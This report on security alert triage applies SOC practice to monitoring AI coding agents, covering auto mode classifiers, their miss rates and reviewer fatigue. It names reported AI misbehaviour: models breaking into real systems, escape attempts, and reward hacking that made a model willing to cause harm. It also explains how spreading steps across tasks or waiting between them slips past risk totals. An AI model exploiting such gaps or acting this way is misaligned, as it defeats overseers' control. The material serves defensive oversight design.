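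Alerts are also easier to interpret in groups. In the database attack, 1,100 of the 1,101 alerts concerned the same server. An analyst who received them one at a time would have had to notice the pattern in a busy queue. Grouping them by machine would have produced one very unusual case, since the average machine raised only 0.14 alerts in a four-hour period.

Grouping alerts by user brings together the alerts caused by an intruder who moves between machines with one stolen account. Grouping works less well for machines and accounts that many people share, because unrelated alerts end up in the same group. At the supercomputing centre, about 2% of the targeted machines received 55% of the alerts.

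### Adding up risk before alerting

Risk-based alerting assigns points to each alert and notifies an analyst only when the total for a user or machine passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be too common to investigate. If all three occur on one computer within a day, they might mean that a malicious file has infected it and an intruder is copying data out.

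Companies that use this method have informally reported large improvements, often in conference talks, including an 80% reduction in alerts at one company. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test.

The researchers used eight sets of alerts from five environments. One was a real company's network, where they simulated an attack while staff and customers used it as usual. The other four were test networks with simulated users. The sets ranged from 170 to about 23,000 alerts, and the researchers knew which alerts came from the attacks.

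They tested five assumptions taken from practice or common sense. An alert might be more likely to be real if:

- its rule has a high severity rating
- many alerts concern the same machine at about the same time
- those alerts come from several different rules
- alerts of its type are rare
- alerts of its type do not follow a regular schedule

The researchers gave every alert a score between zero and one under each of the five assumptions, then ranked the alerts by a weighted average of those scores. They used a ranking instead of a threshold so that the results would apply to SOCs with different amounts of staff. To test the method fairly, they chose the weights for each of the eight sets of alerts using only the other seven.

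On average, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time. Ranking by severity alone gave 72%, and guessing would give 50%. The best single assumption, that alerts from several different rules within an hour are a bad sign, scored 87%. An attack with several steps tends to set off different rules, while a misconfigured program may set off the same one thousands of times. Ranking by rarity or irregular timing did not do significantly better than guessing.

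For the two sets with the smallest share of true alerts, the researchers also worked out what would happen if analysts had time for only the top 10% of alerts.

| Alert set | All alerts | True alerts | True alerts in top 10%, by severity | True alerts in top 10%, by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS, network alerts | 9,186 | 44 | 28.6 on average | 43 |
| DEDALE, Windows alerts | 1,819 | 51 | 7.7 on average | 50 |

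Analysts would have read 90% fewer alerts and missed one true alert in each set. The attack in each set raised dozens of alerts, so they would still have had many chances to notice it. About 95% of the top-ranked network alerts and 73% of the top-ranked Windows alerts were false, so analysts would also still have read many false alarms.

Results are likely to be worse in many real SOCs, partly because the share of true alerts in the test data was unusually high. Even in the network set it was 0.5%, about 60 times the share at the supercomputing centre. The researchers left out another 130,000 network alerts from DEDALE because only two came from the attack, too few for stable results. Those alerts were probably closer to what a real SOC handles.

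The other reason is that the main results use alerts from both before and after the one being scored, which means waiting about half an hour to score it. With only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely better than ranking by severity. The method is therefore much more promising for a review queue than for decisions that can't wait.

### Grouping alerts from AI agents

AI agents produce plenty of benign triggers too. An agent may read a file of access keys because the program it is writing has to connect to a database. If a monitor raises an alert each time this happens, reviewers will soon learn to ignore it. A company could instead add up points for each task. Suppose the threshold for an alert is eight points, and an agent takes these steps while fixing a login page:

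| Time | Step | Possible innocent reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Reads a file of access keys | The program needs to connect to a database | 3 |
| 10:09 | Turns off a security test | The test is out of date | 3 |
| 10:15 | Uploads a file to an unfamiliar website | The user wants to share the results | 4 |

No single step reaches the threshold, but together the three steps score 10. The reviewer gets one alert that shows all three steps and the user's original request, which may explain them. Each type of step should count only once per task. Otherwise, an agent that reads the same file 50 times would score 150 points without doing anything unusual.

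An offline monitor would score all three steps together. A blocking monitor would have counted only six points before the upload, but it could add the upload's four points before allowing it, and so stop the most harmful step. If the upload came first, the monitor would let it through.

Grouping by task fails if someone spreads the steps over several tasks. A person misusing the agent could ask it to find the keys on Monday, turn off the test on Tuesday and upload the file on Wednesday. Each task would score only three or four points. Grouping a week's alerts by account would put all three steps in the same group.

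But a busy account collects many points from harmless activity. If it runs 200 tasks a day and 2% of them raise a three-point false alarm, it gains 12 points and passes the threshold every day. The company would have to set a higher threshold for busy accounts, or add points together only when the steps involve the same file or key.

Grouping by agent is useful when several people share one long-running agent. One person might ask it to collect customer records, and another might ask it to email its latest results to an outside address. Neither person's account looks suspicious, but the agent's record contains both steps. If the agent hands work to a second agent, the second agent's record needs to include the original task's identifier, or the points will be split between two totals.

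All three groupings would miss some harm. Suppose an agent manages a company's backups. In week one, it writes a script that copies a project's settings every night. In week three, a user asks for an easier way to recover from a crash, so the agent adds the customer database to the script. In week five, it moves the copies to cheaper storage. In week eight, it gives access to the storage folder to an outside contractor who needs the settings.

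Each step is a reasonable response to a request and scores no points, so the total stays at zero even though the contractor can now read the customer database. Even if each step had scored a point or two, a total covering only the past week would have dropped those points before the next step occurred. Uetz and colleagues note that attackers could exploit this by leaving long gaps between steps.

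Adding up points over eight weeks would keep these weak signals, but the busy account above would collect about 670 harmless points in that time. The company would be more likely to find the problem by checking the result of the steps, for example with a weekly list of every outsider who can read customer data.

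## How alerts are escalated and harmful actions stopped

Ranking puts the most worrying alerts first, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. A SOC's best investigators don't have time to read every alert, so junior staff check each one quickly and escalate the difficult ones, passing them to more experienced colleagues, who spend longer on each one.

### Three tiers of analysts

SOCs generally have three tiers of analysts, according to *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a paper on testing SOCs with simulated attacks.

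Tier 1 analysts decide whether an alert could be real. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a chat interface for security staff, describes them as having about a year's experience and relying mainly on what the security software displays. In the SOC that protects Microsoft itself, Tier 1 handles the alerts that it can usually resolve within seconds or minutes. It escalates a case if no written procedure covers it or if the repair is more involved, such as isolating a computer from the network and cleaning it.

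Tier 2 works out what happened and how to contain it. Its analysts add evidence that Tier 1 had no time to collect, such as logs from other machines and information about known attackers. Some alerts skip Tier 1. In Microsoft's *Introduction to Security operations (SecOps)*, Tier 2 also responds to alerts about the systems a business depends on most.

Sources differ on what Tier 3 does. In *SAIBERSOC*, it designs the response when an attack threatens critical operations. At Microsoft, it mostly hunts for sophisticated attackers, and it also helps with forensic work in major incidents. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), it also tunes detection rules, which affects the alerts that Tier 1 will receive.

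In Microsoft's example, a Tier 1 analyst takes a malware alert from the queue and sees that the computer may need to be isolated. A Tier 2 analyst then takes the lead and checks the first analyst's conclusions, perhaps using the SIEM for wider context. The Tier 1 analyst can stay on the case to learn.

The US non-profit MITRE's guide *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) recommends writing down response steps and escalation paths in advance, while leaving analysts some freedom to follow their intuition.

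### How a backlog grows

Suppose a SOC always has five Tier 1 analysts on duty and an alert takes 10 minutes on average. The team can then handle 30 alerts an hour:

**Capacity per hour = analysts on duty × 60 / minutes per alert**

Alerts have to wait even when fewer than 30 arrive, because some hours are busier than others and some alerts take longer to handle. The table uses a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and widely varying handling times.

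| Alerts per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 55 minutes |
| 33 | 110% | Grows without limit |

At 33 alerts an hour, the backlog grows by three every hour. It reaches 72 after a day and 504 after a week, when a new alert waits about 17 hours. After four weeks, the wait is nearly three days. A sixth analyst would raise capacity to 36 an hour, but the team would need another week to clear the first week's backlog.

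Escalating more cases only moves the work to the next tier. Suppose Tier 1 receives 27 alerts an hour and escalates 10% of them, and each escalated case takes a Tier 2 analyst two hours. Tier 2 then needs 5.4 analysts, so a team of six can keep up. If hurried Tier 1 analysts start escalating 15%, Tier 2 needs more than eight, and a team of six falls behind by about 25 cases a day. The threshold for escalation therefore has to suit the number of staff available to handle the escalated cases.

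### The case against tiers

Critics say tiers waste much of this scarce time. Each handover causes a delay and forces the next analyst to rebuild the context, according to London Loves Business' *From detection to resolution*. In the example above, if Tier 2 spent 20 minutes catching up on each case, 2.7 handovers an hour would take nearly all of one analyst's time.

Tier 1 jobs can also be dull. Forrester's *Tear Down The Tiered Analyst System In The SOC* argues that analysts get little sense of accomplishment if they never follow an alert to its end. They often learn how to use a particular product but not how to investigate. Deloitte's *Future of the SOC* compares the tiered system to an IT help desk, where new staff can follow step-by-step instructions because the range of possible problems is limited. Security alerts require more judgement, and the first tier has too little time and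 expertise to evaluate them all.

In a flat team, each analyst handles an alert from start to finish. Forrester reports that this has worked at large companies and security vendors. MSSP Alert's *Going tierless* argues that eight to 10 experienced analysts could replace a tiered team of 12. But its example has three shift teams of three, or nine analysts, so most of the staff saving disappears.

These opinion pieces aren't strong evidence because they don't compare how many attacks each kind of team misses. Tiers may also return informally, which the podcast SuperSOC calls "shadow tiering". This seems likely wherever a few people are much better than their colleagues at hard cases. The complaint about lost context is the most convincing, but a SOC could deal with much of it by requiring better notes at each handover.

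### Approve, check, hold or refuse

A bank has no time to escalate a card payment to a person, so for doubtful payments it relies on a step-up check, the extra identity check described earlier.

Take the card issuer from the previous section, which loses $200 if it approves a fraudulent payment and $10 if it refuses a genuine one. Suppose a step-up check stops 90% of thieves and costs an average of $1 per genuine payment, because some customers give up. If p is the chance of fraud, the expected costs are:

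- **Approve:** 200p
- **Check:** 20p + (1 − p)
- **Refuse:** 10(1 − p)

The issuer should approve payments with less than about a 0.6% chance of fraud, refuse those above 31% and check everything in between. Without the check, it would refuse every payment above about 5%. For payments with a 10% chance of fraud, nine in ten of those refusals would block a legitimate customer, and the check would let most of these customers complete their purchase.

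A step-up check doesn't help when a scammer has persuaded the customer to send the money, since the real customer will pass it. For a bank transfer, the bank can hold the payment while an investigator calls the customer and looks at the account, then releases or refuses it. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold could make a genuine customer miss the deadline for buying a house, and it doesn't work when the customer is waiting at a till.

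### Auto mode as a tiered system

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, also has tiers, with software making the early decisions and the user deciding only as a last resort.

| Tier | What it does | When it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Allow file reading, edits inside the project and anything the user has specifically permitted | The action is of any other kind |
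| Quick filter | Answers yes or no without reasoning, leaning towards a block | It would block the action |
| Reasoning check | Considers the same material at length, then allows or blocks | It has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in the session |
| User | Decides how to proceed | |

Some users had allowed Claude Code to run any Python program. Auto mode suspends such broad permissions because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

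The classifier has more than 20 rules about what to block, covering actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside code and bypassing review. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent decided to do on its own counts as unauthorised.

An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions in case something it read caused it to misbehave.

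Anthropic measured the system on three sets of actions:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

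The reasoning check releases about a tenth of the harmful actions, which the quick filter alone would have stopped. Unlike a Tier 2 analyst, the check gets no new evidence.

### Later tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for real actions.

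*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. In this stress test, mentioned earlier, auto mode caught only 19% of the harmful actions. One reason is that 37% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions it did examine and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The researchers deliberately left the target or risk of each task unclear, and they attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to this. A company whose staff give vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

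Sometimes the words of a command don't reveal what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code, because a project file defines "clean" differently.

The Caper system runs each command in a sealed environment without internet access and records what changes. An AI model reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool did something harmful that the command didn't reveal. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

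When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the share of harmful tasks that ended in damage fell from 63% to 7%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 15% to 10%. The larger drop is partly due to the test, which Wu and colleagues built around harm that text alone doesn't show. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they didn't test auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

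A further experiment is more informative, because it kept the judging model the same and changed only its evidence.

| What the judging model received | Harmful tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

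Predicting a command's effects made the model safer but no better at recognising harmless commands, whereas observing the effects removed nearly all the false alarms. This supports the SOC practice of having each tier collect new evidence. Anthropic now does this in a limited way by giving auto mode's classifier the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Blocking compared with later review

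A monitor that blocks actions can prevent harm altogether, while a later review can only limit or repair it. This difference matters more when the harm happens quickly or can't be undone. A review the next day may be soon enough if an agent deletes a file that has a backup, but a review an hour later may be too late if the agent publishes a password.

| Measure | Harm it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
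|---|---|---|
| Refusing a card payment | The whole loss | A lost sale, and perhaps a lost customer |
| Holding a payment | The whole loss, if the investigator decides correctly | A late payment |
| Isolating a computer | Spread to other machines and further theft of data | An employee who can't work, or a service that stops |
| Blocking an agent's action | The effects of that action | Usually one more attempt |
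| Ending an agent's task | That action and any that would have followed | The unfinished work |
| Reviewing transcripts later | Repeats, and damage that can be undone | The reviewer's time |

Wu and colleagues also tested a system called YoloFS, which lets the agent run a command, shows it which files changed and leaves it to undo any damage. Of the 102 harmful tasks, 35% ended in damage, compared with 8% for Caper. The agent reversed something in 66 of the tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in damage. The work was done safely in 23% of the tasks, compared with 61% for Caper. Caper discards just the blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked.

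Caper and YoloFS differ in who judges the effects as well as in timing, since Caper uses a separate model while YoloFS relies on the agent that caused them. On the broader tasks, YoloFS allowed 21% harm, compared with 20% when no approval was required. That difference could be chance, but the researchers point out that nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it.

Blocking slows the agent down. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, so an agent running 500 commands would wait about 27 minutes. An offline monitor would cause no delay. Still, an automatic check interrupts people much less than manual approval does. In *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

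The right threshold for isolating a computer automatically depends on the computer. Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100 in lost work, and that isolating one with an intruder on it avoids $50,000 of damage. By the cost rule from earlier, software should isolate the laptop automatically if the chance of a break-in is above 0.2%. For a server, an outage might cost $40,000 and a break-in $500,000, which raises the threshold to 8%. Below that threshold, it is better to have an analyst look first.

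Some users of auto mode make similar distinctions. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who approves each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Another engineer, at the self-driving company Nuro, approves actions by hand when the agent reviews colleagues' code.

### Ending the task at the first flag

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced the stricter classifier mentioned earlier. At the first flag in a hacking test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The announcement followed the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

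The classifier checks for escape attempts, aggressive probing of the test environment, and models unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic built a similar classifier for some of its training environments, with changes to avoid teaching models to evade it. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to monitor the models continuously and to end any test in which a model exceeds its permitted scope.

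Ending the task at the first block denies the agent another attempt. Suppose a monitor has a 17% chance of missing each harmful action, and the misses are independent. An agent that keeps trying until it has been blocked three times in a row has a 43% chance of getting a harmful action through, compared with 17% if the first block ends the task. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real attempts are likely to be similar, which makes the misses less independent, and because Anthropic says that an agent usually finds a safer approach after a block.

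But ending tasks requires a very low false-positive rate. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, 87% of harmless tasks with 500 checked actions would end early if errors are independent. To keep that below 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one action in 50,000. A company can accept more false alarms in a hacking test than in a customer's work, because it can rerun the test and because an escape could harm outsiders.

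### Agents that refer their own cases

An agent can also escalate a decision itself by asking a person before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when language models do this. In their framework, asking costs a person some time, and acting costs nothing unless the model is wrong. If p is the chance that the model is right, it should escalate when:

**p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)**

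If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The researchers gave eight models yes-or-no questions from real data, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan and whether readers would find a comment toxic. The prompt usually included how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases.

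This threshold varied widely, even between models from the same company. It was about 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 81% for a much larger one. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could overwhelm its reviewers even if it kept the same instructions.

Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, and averages could hide large errors. Overall, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan questions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

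Telling the models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating helped most when they also had time to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 62% to 79%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained that Qwen model to work through the cost calculation. It made almost no errors, even on questions about films that it hadn't trained on, but the prompt had supplied the accuracy figure. When the prompt left that figure out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

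A coding agent about to delete a branch has no such figure. If it has misunderstood the request, it may be confident that the user wants the deletion, and so it won't ask. A malicious agent would have no reason to ask either. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better than these eight, and real tasks involve more than yes-or-no choices. But even an agent with good judgement can refer only the cases it recognises as doubtful, so its questions can't replace a separate monitor. Before deploying a new model, a company should also measure how often it escalates.

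A separate model can decide when to escalate another model's work. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained one to predict when an AI content moderator was wrong. The predictor used the moderator's stated confidence and the probabilities the moderator assigned to its possible answers, and it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing methods.

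The moderator could also report why it was unsure. If it lacked evidence, the case went to a senior reviewer, and if the rules didn't cover the case, the case prompted a change to the rules. A company could treat its agents' questions the same way. The user can answer a question about which branches to delete, but if agents keep asking whether they may delete branches on a shared server, the company needs a rule.

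## What happens to people who review alerts all day

In practice, analysts get worse at reviewing alerts for several reasons, although the queue calculations in the previous section assumed that they judge the 200th alert as well as the first. Analysts may have too little time for each alert (overload) or learn to dismiss a familiar message without reading it (habituation). They may also lose concentration during a long watch (loss of vigilance) or overlook real harm because it almost never appears (the rare-target effect).

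People often call all of this alert fatigue, but the causes need different remedies.

| Effect | Main cause | Would a break help? |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts than the staff have time for | No, the queue keeps growing |
| Habituation | The same harmless alert, again and again | A little, but the habit soon returns |
| Loss of vigilance | A long, uneventful watch | Yes |
| Rare-target effect | Real cases hardly ever appear | No, they are just as rare afterwards |

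Analysts are overloaded mostly because there are too many alerts for the number of staff. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper from a security training organisation, gives the example of a company with 4,500 alerts a day. Spending 10 minutes on each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. A team of 20 would have about two minutes per alert, however attentive and motivated they were.

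The classic evidence on vigilance comes from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas an X-ray stays in view until the reader moves on. An alert in a queue is more like the X-ray, since it also stays available while the analyst examines it.

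### Why people miss rare things

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a little like baggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%. When tools were rare, people gave up sooner, often in less time than they typically needed to find one.

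This is partly reasonable. If tools almost never appear, a vague shape is probably something else, so people should want more evidence before reporting a tool. Other misses are slips. In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, which is a good reason to let reviewers reopen an alert they have just closed.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in computer security. They gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

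Kaspersky, a security company, notes that the experiment had only 33 participants, all students. Each person in the 1% condition received three attacks, so one mistake changed that person's score by 33 percentage points.

Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox", in which people get worse at noticing attacks as software removes more of them. The software is usually still worth having. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are attacks, and the reader has the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured. Without a filter, the reader misses 16 attacks. If a filter removes 90 of the attacks, the other 10 make up about 1% of the remaining messages, and the reader misses three. If the reader's miss rate had stayed at 16%, we would expect them to miss only 1.6.

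People who review alerts see only the activity that raised one, so the rate that matters for them is precision, the share of alerts that are real. A filter that discards harmless alerts makes real cases more common in the queue and easier to notice. But a blocking monitor that stops most harmful actions leaves fewer successful ones for whoever reads the transcripts later.

People are also more likely to miss the types of target that appear least often. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly catches agents deleting the wrong files could still overlook much rarer cases of sabotage in the same queue.

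### Burnout and staff turnover

SOC analysts do this work for months or years, and many become exhausted or leave. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues studied the problem as anthropologists. They spent six months in one company's SOC, then checked their explanation against field notes from a university's SOC.

Researchers who studied two SOCs attributed burnout to vicious cycles in how SOCs manage their staff. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which managers don't trust an inexperienced analyst with harder work, so the analyst learns little and performs badly. This reduces the managers' trust further, until the analyst quits. Repetitive work makes matters worse. Microsoft (2020), in advice based on the same model of burnout, explains that analysts need variety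 to be creative and creativity to grow. Two SOCs are too few to show how common these cycles are, but the explanation suggests that reducing alerts alone would not stop burnout.

Thimmaraju and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by Tines, which sells automation software to SOCs. In it, 71% of analysts reported burnout and 64% were considering leaving within a year. Far fewer seem to actually leave. In another survey the paper cites, 23% of SOC leaders reported losing up to 19% of their staff annually, though some lost 40% or more. Filling a vacancy took seven months on average.

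Turnover can cause overload. Suppose a team of 12 loses three analysts a year and takes seven months to replace each one. On average, it is short of 1.75 people, or about 15% of its capacity. If the work would keep a full team busy 90% of the time, the remaining staff have about 5% more than they can handle, and the backlog keeps growing.

SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026) covered 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 senior executives. Among the executives, 59% said management pays close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 32% of practitioners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that, for the third year in a row, purpose and growth ranked above pay as reasons to stay. This ranking fits the idea that burnout depends partly on what analysts get to do and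 learn.

The professional association ISC2 (2025) found that 47% of workers across cybersecurity felt overwhelmed by their workload. AI has not clearly relieved them. Channel Insider's *ISC2* (2026), a news report on the association's survey of 856 professionals, describes checking AI outputs as a new source of stress. In the same survey, 35% spent less time on hands-on work and 32% spent more (ISC2, 2026).

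These surveys measure how people feel about their jobs. They don't measure how many attacks burned-out analysts miss.

### The alarms at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target, even though its security software had raised correct alerts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the events, mainly from press reports.

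| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | The attackers install software there for moving stolen data out, and a second security product, FireEye, raises alerts |
| 2 December | The attackers update their software, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts leaving the network |
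| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, which concluded that the first alarms came before any card data had left Target's network. A quick response could have prevented the theft. Target's FireEye software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. Many companies did the same because the function sometimes blocked legitimate email and web traffic.

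The evidence that alert fatigue affected Target's security team is weak, although Target is a famous example of it. The Senate staff wrote only that the team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The alert's label, "malware.binary", did not indicate what the software did. To judge whether the team was careless, we would need to know how many alerts with that label had been harmless.

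Grouping the alerts by machine might have made them harder to dismiss, because two products had flagged the same server within about two days.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, tested human reviewers directly. The testers worked in a specially built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about how they handled permission requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

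The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The full breakdown is:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The drop looks like habituation, though loss of vigilance and the rarity of dangerous commands could also have contributed. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may already have been quicker to click through requests.

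Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143. They would still have missed 83%, and most of those misses must have another cause. Testers may have approved commands without reading them, perhaps from habits formed before the session, or they may not have understood the danger.

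The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer working on a live database would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas harmful commands in real work can be subtle. The true rate for ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

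Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The comparison also counts only the dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but Anthropic published no such figure for the testers.

### Commands, plans and real sessions

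In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of requests to run a single command. Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because a careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine.

People are much more critical when Claude asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan is usually easier to understand than a command, and changing it early saves work later. However, people often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have noticed a danger. The higher rejection rate suggests that users pay attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful one.

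Many users also respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Frequent requests can leave a company with less human review than it thinks it has.

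Auto mode also did better than manual approval at every level of severity in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison involves real work, but people chose their own settings and may have used them for different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 63 sessions of each kind contained serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

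### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Expert reviewers at an AI company can make similar mistakes. AI developers train agents on simulated tasks called training environments, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person had to decide whether each flag was right.

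Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These mistakes can be serious. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to take harmful actions in simulations to succeed at its tasks.

Problems were probably not rare enough to explain the wrong dismissals. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Overload is a more plausible explanation, since problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the wrong dismissals or how many there were, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

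Wrongly dismissing an alert can be worse than leaving it unread, because the alert then looks reviewed instead of staying in the queue, where somebody might still find it.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they review more, sending them more cases could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple simulation. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

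**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here n is the number of cases the reviewer has handled, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% for the first 25 cases, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An AI model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions by mistake.

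| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
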